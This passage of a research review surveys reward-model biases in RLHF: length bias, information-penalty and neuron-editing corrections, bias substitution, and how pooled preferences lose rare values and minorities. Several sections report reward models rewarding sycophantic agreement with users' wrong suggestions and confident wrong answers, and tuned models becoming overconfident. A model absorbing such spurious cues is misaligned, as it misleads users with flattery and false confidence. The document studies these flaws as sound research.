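Li and colleagues used natural data for their experiments on length. They trained reward models on a public dataset from the developer Skywork, then used them to tune two 8-billion-parameter language models on 20,000 prompts. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction following. "Skywork" in the table refers to the developer's own public reward model, the ordinary baseline.

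| Starting model | Before | Skywork | Length penalty | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.83 | 63.31 | 61.36 | 62.80 | 66.20 |
| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 55.68 | 56.94 | 56.54 | 55.34 | 59.25 |

InfoRM left both models' scores roughly unchanged, while DIR raised them by more than three points. With the first model, most of DIR's lead over InfoRM came from TriviaQA, where DIR scored 55.9% and InfoRM 30.6%. On the other eight benchmarks, the average difference was 0.7 points, and InfoRM was ahead of the Skywork model. With the second model, DIR's lead was spread across more of the benchmarks. DIR also did better in open-ended conversation, where its chatbots beat their starting models about 56% of the time, compared with 47% and 52% for InfoRM.

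It is less clear that reducing length bias produced these gains. DIR lowered the correlation between length and score only modestly, though no other method did better. In the training data, the chosen answers averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, with the prompt included. Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary training produces a preference for longer answers even when the data don't favour them. But they calculated the correlation across answers to different prompts, so it could also arise if some kinds of prompt have both longer answers and higher scores.

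A heavier penalty can correct some mistakes while introducing others. RM-Bench has hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and easy pairs, in which the better answer does. Raising DIR's weight from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4% but reduced it on easy pairs from 88.9% to 74.9%. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score rose by less than a point.

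All these comparisons come from the developers of rival methods. Li and colleagues tried seven weights for DIR and used the best, but they don't describe a similar search for InfoRM. The planted prefixes are easier to handle than most natural cues. A prefix is a fixed string in a fixed place, and the researchers added it without regard to content. Length varies continuously, and longer responses usually contain more real detail, so a method that works on prefixes may still fail to separate length from quality.

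### Biases in strong reward models

Even recent reward models trained on carefully selected data still respond to spurious cues. Fein and colleagues tested five such models for length bias and other biases, and found some form of length bias in all five. None was trained with an information penalty, so the results show how much bias remains but not whether a penalty would fix it.

One test for overconfidence added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to short answers. All five reward models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, when a good reward model should do the opposite. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The order of answer options also affected the scores, which differed by 2% to 28% between positions.

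To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, and added a user's suggestion to each. The table shows how often the model preferred the answer that agreed with the user.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
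| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

They also found that scores depended slightly on which language model's style an answer resembled. They measured how much more likely an answer was under one language model than under others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4.

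Some of these biases are easy to reduce after training. Fein and colleagues averaged the representations of answers with a cue and those without it, took the difference between the two averages as the cue's direction, and removed that direction from every representation. Among answers to the same prompt, removing the length direction reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04. Overall accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

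The method did not work for sycophancy, because it could not make the models agree less with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with right ones. An information penalty may have the same problem, because users are often right, and agreement with them then helps to predict the label.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons instead. They name five cues: length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Using 500 examples, they find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with each cue. When the reward model scores a new answer, they replace those activations with their median values, so that differences in the cue affect the score less. The edit changes fewer than 2% of neurons.

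The edit had little direct effect on bias. With FsfairX, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on pairs in which the better answer was shorter rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%. Subtracting a length penalty raised it to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5% when the better answer was longer. The edit avoided this trade-off mainly because it changed very little.

Shinoda and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter reward model to label training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Editing the reward model's neurons raised Llama's win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%, and from 37.5% to 41.9% after correction for length. The answers did not become shorter, so suppressing the five cues may have helped in some way other than reducing length. With Gemma-2-9b-it, however, labels from the same edited reward model slightly reduced the uncorrected win rate.

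### When removing one cue strengthens another

A correction can work as intended and still leave the language model worse off. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution" when training pressure moves from the corrected cue to another one. A simple case from their proofs shows how it happens. Suppose a reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and quality with equal weight, and that these features have a joint Gaussian distribution in the starting model's answers. Developers then remove length from the score. Compared with training on the original score, the average of each remaining feature j changes by

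change in j = −Cov(length, j) / τ,

where Cov is the covariance in the starting model's answers and τ is the strength of the drift penalty. If longer answers tend to be less confident, the covariance is negative and removing length makes the tuned model more confident. If longer answers tend to be better, removing length reduces quality. Rewarding length had also been encouraging whatever went with it, and the correction takes that encouragement away. By the same reasoning, an information penalty that weakened length without removing it would cause a smaller shift of the same kind.

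Their length-penalty experiment followed this pattern. They tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a strong reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The table compares no penalty with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No length penalty | Heaviest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
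| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it separates right from wrong answers perfectly. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works and found none that measured the tuned model's confidence.

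Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, but it may in others. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict in which Reddit users judged them to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so penalizing length under the formula above would tend to favour them.

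Methods that target several cues can reduce this risk, but their corrections may interfere with one another. In a test by Li and colleagues with 40% of comparisons altered, accuracy on adversarial pairs was 82.6% for the standard model, 88.6% when DIR targeted only the flattering prefix, and 84.4% when it targeted both the prefix and length. Adding the length correction removed most of that gain, although the combined version did best on RM-Bench.

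## What is known about rare and minority preferences

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how an information penalty on a reward model's representation affects rare values or minority preferences. The controlled tests planted misleading cues in the training data, but none planted a value that matters to annotators but seldom decides a comparison. Yang and colleagues may have unintentionally come close to such a test when InfoRM failed to penalize mathematics solutions without a boxed answer, but they did not vary how often a boxed answer decided a comparison.

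### The nearest test

The closest experiment is in Kim and Kim's *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). It studies Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which lets one reward model serve people with different tastes. An encoder turns some of a user's past choices into a noisy vector, and the reward model scores answers using both the text and this vector. The loss includes a KL penalty of the same form as the one Miao and colleagues use in InfoRM, but VPL's penalty limits what the vector reveals about the user and leaves the text uncompressed.

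Each simulated user cared about one quality. One dataset had two types of user, who valued helpfulness or honesty, and another added types who valued instruction-following or truthfulness. GPT-4's ratings of each quality determined the users' choices. The table shows the share of dimensions in the encoder's user vector that still varied between users after training. A share of zero means the encoder gives every user the same vector.

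| Language model | Penalty weight β | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0000003 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.000003 | 88% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00003 | 14% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0000003 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000003 | 91% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00003 | 91% | 0% |

With four types, the information about users vanished at every penalty weight. VPL then predicted about 57% of choices correctly, no better than an ordinary reward model that has no information about the user.

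The size of the penalty was probably not the main reason the information was lost. With two types, the information vanished at the smallest weight and survived at a larger one. All the weights are also tiny: identifying one of four equally common types takes 1.39 nats, which adds only about 0.00004 nats to the loss at the largest β. Raising accuracy from 57% to 62%, which Kim and Kim achieved with a corrected method, would lower the prediction loss by roughly 0.02 nats, several hundred times as much. Keeping the information would therefore have lowered the total loss, even with the penalty.

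Kim and Kim suggest that noisy choices make the encoder unstable, and that the reward model learns to predict the choices from the text alone, without using the vector. This qualifies the earlier argument that moderate compression poses little threat to a minority the model can identify, because that argument describes the best attainable model, which training may not reach.

Their correction pairs each user with an imaginary one who makes the reverse choice in every comparison, and trains the encoder to give the two users opposite vectors. With this change, the vectors kept the information at every weight they tried. *VISTA* (2026), a method for inferring a user's values from a few survey answers, has since adopted the idea. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) deliberately penalizes the information that a user's vector keeps about past interactions, so the problem is likely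 to come up again.

The experiment shows how a reward model can lose information about who is choosing. However, none of the four types was rare, and each quality could matter on any prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how a reward model treats a value that applies to one prompt in a thousand.

### The missing experiment

In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could replace 10%, 1% or 0.1% of 100,000 ordinary comparisons with ones whose prompts call for a particular value, such as the drug warning. Only one answer in each would contain the warning, and the label would always favour that answer. An equal number of comparisons would contain a misleading cue that predicts the label just as reliably, such as a quotation credited to a famous name.

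They would then train InfoRM with β at 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, keeping its 128 dimensions throughout, and repeat each run several times. Two measurements on new pairs would matter most:

- **Recall of the value:** how often the reward model prefers the answer with the warning.
- **Removal of the cue:** how close the model comes to choosing the famous name only half the time when the answers are otherwise equal.

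With 1,000 test pairs for each, the standard error would be about one percentage point when the true rate is 90%. The break-even calculation predicts that at β = 0.1 the model would keep values with frequencies of 10% and 1% but mostly lose one with a frequency of 0.1%. It also predicts that the cue and the value would disappear at the same penalty weight. If some weight removed the cue but kept the equally rare value, that would be strong evidence in the penalty's favor.

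Three controls would make the result easier to interpret. A pretrained language model may already associate good medical answers with warnings, so one run should leave out the planted comparisons, and another should plant an arbitrary rule that the model could not have learned in pretraining. A third run should use ten times as much data while holding each share fixed. If recall at 0.1% rises, the model had too few examples, but if it stays low, the penalty is the more likely cause.

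The penalty may weaken a value without deleting it, so some test pairs should put the warning in a curt answer and omit it from a flattering one. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) offers six tasks for checking which dimensions of preference a reward model's representation captures. A similar probe for the warning could show whether the representation has lost the information or the final layers do not use it.

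Testing minority preferences requires a separate run. Researchers could have a tenth of annotators reverse their choices on one topic, then train the reward model with and without the annotators' identities. Without identities, the model should fail to recover the minority's view even with no information penalty (β = 0).

### Rare cases in image classifiers

The older evidence about rare cases comes mostly from image classification. Feldman (2019) asked in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* why networks that memorize their training labels, including apparently useless ones, still predict well. His answer assumes long-tailed data, in which many kinds of example each appear very rarely.

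Suppose a dataset of n examples contains a single example of some unusual kind. The learner cannot tell whether that kind will make up one in n future cases or one in a billion. If it is the former, memorizing the label will probably improve predictions for the whole kind. If it is the latter, memorizing does almost no harm. The learner does best by fitting the example in both cases. Feldman proves that

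expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × expected number of misfitted one-off examples,

where a one-off example is the only one of its kind in the training data and τ₁ depends on how the frequencies are distributed. In his illustration, there are 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then one-offs, and each one the model misfits adds at least 0.47/50,000 to the expected error. With ten equally common labels, failing to learn from any of them costs about 7 percentage points, when the best possible error is about 15%.

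*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of rare features. But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorization can do harm when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

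The argument applies only loosely to information penalties. Feldman's theorem concerns labels that a model can't infer from the rest of the data. If a value applies in 0.1% of 100,000 comparisons, the model has 100 examples and may be able to learn a general rule. The specific facts behind the value are closer to the labels in the theorem, since each dangerous pair of medicines may appear only once, though a model may have learned many of these pairs in pretraining. A small representation alone also doesn't prevent memorization, as the earlier example of a memorizing encoder showed.

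In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied pruning, which removes a network's less important weights. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested whether the change in each class's accuracy differed from the average change.

| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significantly different change |
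|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

At the 5% significance threshold, about 50 classes would pass by chance, so the result for 30% pruning is weak. At 50% pruning, the uneven effect is clear, even though overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. The losses were also more concentrated than the gains.

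Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression harms predictions on less frequent cases. But ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so this table can't show that rarity caused the losses. They also examined the images on which pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed. In a study with 85 people, 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, and 44% required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of other images. Pruning seems to affect difficult, ambiguous and mislabeled images most, and some of those are also unusual.

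Pruning removes some of a network's weights, but the network's representation may still contain a great deal about the input. InfoRM's information penalty limits the representation and leaves all the weights in place. The difference could matter, since Hooker and colleagues found that another form of compression, storing weights as eight-bit integers, significantly affected only 119 classes. Image compression is a somewhat closer parallel because it directly limits the bits that describe an input. *Gone With the Bits* (2025) reports racial bias when neural networks compress faces to low bit rates. These studies are a good reason to test rare values separately, but they don't show that InfoRM loses them.

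### How pooling treats a minority

There is more theory on minority preferences, because part of the loss occurs even without compression. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a standard reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each answer any score.

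For example, suppose one reply to bad news contains a long expression of sympathy, another contains one sentence of sympathy, and a third contains none. Suppose also that 60% of annotators prefer them in that order, while the other 40% like the one-sentence version best, then the one with none, then the long one.

| Reply | Wins against long | Wins against one sentence | Wins against none | Borda count |
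|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long sympathy | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| One sentence | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| No sympathy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted Bradley–Terry model scores the reply with one sentence of sympathy 0.3 points above the reply with long sympathy, even though 60% of annotators prefer the long version. The minority benefits because the majority also finds its favourite reply tolerable. If the minority made up less than a third of annotators, the long version would come first. It would also come first if the reply without sympathy were left out, so the ranking of two answers can depend on a third answer that nobody likes best.

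In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over strongly supported ones, which can make answers bland. They note that many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, which puts long sympathy first in the example.

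Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-advice chatbot that can mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are richer and lose 1 unit of value from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant gives users an average gain of 3.2 units, but four in five prefer a response that leaves it out. They prove that comparisons between responses cannot always recover the average value on their own, however many a developer collects. They add that giving more weight to intense preferences could also be dangerous, because the people with the most extreme preferences would have the most influence.

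In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how the ratio between two groups of annotators in the training data affects a single reward model. GPT-4 played both groups, with different instructions for each.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

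Most of the loss in accuracy for the minority had already occurred at a ratio of two to one. At ten to one, the model did worse than chance for the minority because it often applied the majority's preference where the groups disagreed. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a language model tuned on a single reward must fall short of what a group wants, by an amount that grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share shrinks. Their reward models had no information penalty, so researchers who later find poor results for a minority must compare them with results at β = 0 before attributing them to compression.

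### Disagreement in recent preference data

In a 2026 study of disagreement in real preference data, Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts on local subjects. Three participants rated each answer as acceptable or not and explained why. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing one winner would discard an answer that most raters accepted. One of the three answer positions won on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

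This result is less striking than it first appears, because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each rating had been an independent random draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two answers with majority support. The result shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but by itself it is not evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. The written explanations provide some evidence, since they include coherent local reasons for accepting the answers that lost. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model.

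*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed open-ended requests from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them, while fewer than a quarter of respondents named any other value. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, others expert opinion, and others unpopular views.

A value that few people mention isn't necessarily a minority preference. The average reply was about 40 words, so many people probably left out things they care about. Nearly everyone might want a warning about dangerous medicines, but few would think to ask for it in a short survey. Respondents disagreed more clearly about how human an AI system should seem and how strict its safeguards should be, with some wanting more of each and others wanting less.

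*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* tests whether a reward model can learn one country's preferences without losing general ones. It uses comparisons from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. The method removes comparisons where a general reward model already predicts the local label, then gives less weight to those where the model disagrees most strongly. With the weighting's temperature at 1, a comparison gets 14% of its normal weight if the general model scores the locally rejected answer two points higher than the locally preferred one.

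The table shows average accuracy for the smaller of two base models, first on all local comparisons and then on those that reflect a country's distinctive preferences.

| Training method | All comparisons | Distinctive comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All local data | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

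The method with the best overall accuracy gained almost nothing on distinctive preferences. The filter alone captured them best but made the model worse than chance overall. The paper defends the weighting by arguing that strong disagreement is more likely to reflect error or extreme views. But it may also reflect a preference that local people hold firmly, and the comparisons do not distinguish between these explanations. High overall accuracy can therefore hide the loss of a minority's distinctive preferences or a rare value.

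### Remedies and their costs

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) divides methods for handling conflicting preferences into those that use information about annotators and those that replace the single score with a distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a distributional method that needs only ordinary comparisons. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and the range tends to be wide when annotators disagree for reasons that aren't in the model's input.

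In a test of the distributional model, some annotators judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. One version of the distributional model did so for 32.1% of prompts when answers were compared by average score, but only 13.4% when they were compared by the bottom 1% of each answer's range of scores. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with either method. The more cautious method protects people who strongly object to an answer, but it could also penalize an answer that a minority badly needs and others dislike. It does little for rare values, because annotators usually agree about them and the model instead has difficulty recognising when they apply.

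Halpern and colleagues propose a set of reward functions that should split on each pair of answers in the same proportions as the annotators, which they call pairwise calibration. The first function fits the observed shares, and each later one fits the remaining error. They prove that a set of size proportional to 1/ε can reduce the average squared error to ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, so their training method does not guarantee this error bound.

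On four datasets, a set of two to four reward functions based on Llama-3-8B usually had a lower error than any single model that must pick a winner in every pair. That standard is easy to beat because such a model can't express how divided people are. If 75% of people prefer one answer, always picking it gives a squared error of 0.06, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can express the 75% as a score gap. The set's main advantage comes when developers tune a separate language model to each function, which keeps answers that a single tuned model would suppress. This requires several annotators for each pair and another training run for every function, and developers must decide which language model should answer each user.

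Pairwise calibration helps minorities much more than it helps rare values. Its error is an average over comparisons, so a set with an error of 0.01 could be completely wrong about a value that decides 1% of them.

Models conditioned on a person or group can serve opposed preferences directly. Kim and Kim's corrected method raised accuracy from about 57% to 62% with four types of user, but by only about one percentage point with two types. Developers need several choices from each person, and personalization can reinforce what users already believe. A personalized model also learns a person's rare values only if that person's past choices involve them. For example, few people will have compared answers about drug interactions.

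Chakraborty and colleagues propose improving results for whichever group is worst off. Their algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats. Then, at each step of reinforcement learning, it improves the language model's score for the group with the lowest reward. The resulting models beat the starting model in 56% to 60% of comparisons judged by the second group's preferences, compared with 45% to 46% for models tuned to a single reward learned from ten-to-one data.

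However, the groups were equal in size when the algorithm sorted the annotators, so a single reward trained on equal groups is a fairer comparison. That model had a win rate of 52% to 54%, which reduces the advantage to between 2 and 8 points. The evaluation also used only 50 prompts, and the experiment doesn't show that the algorithm could find a group that makes up a tenth of annotators. Developers must choose the number of groups in advance, and a group made up mostly of careless annotators could direct the training.

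This approach could be adapted to rare values because the groups don't have to consist of people. If developers treated prompts about drug interactions as a group, a worst-group objective would respond to failures there even if they barely changed the average. But developers would first have to identify the rare situations that matter.

### Preferences that perhaps should not survive

Some researchers argue against preserving every preference. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that an AI system should be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and should reflect people's differing values only where those limits allow. They point out that people often reward agreement over correction, that popular misconceptions are systematic, and that bribery is an ordinary way to get things done in some places. A reward model that faithfully learned these preferences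 would train a language model to flatter, mislead and help with corruption. Kazeev and Phan also discuss the objection that such limits are themselves culturally biased.

Their argument gives good reason not to treat every lost preference as a harm, but it gives little support to an information penalty. A widespread taste for flattery can survive the penalty because it greatly improves prediction, while a drug warning that both accuracy and competence require can be lost because it improves prediction very little. Developers who share Kazeev and Phan's view would therefore need to test for the values they want to protect and the preferences they want to exclude, because a preference's frequency doesn't show whether it should be protected or excluded.
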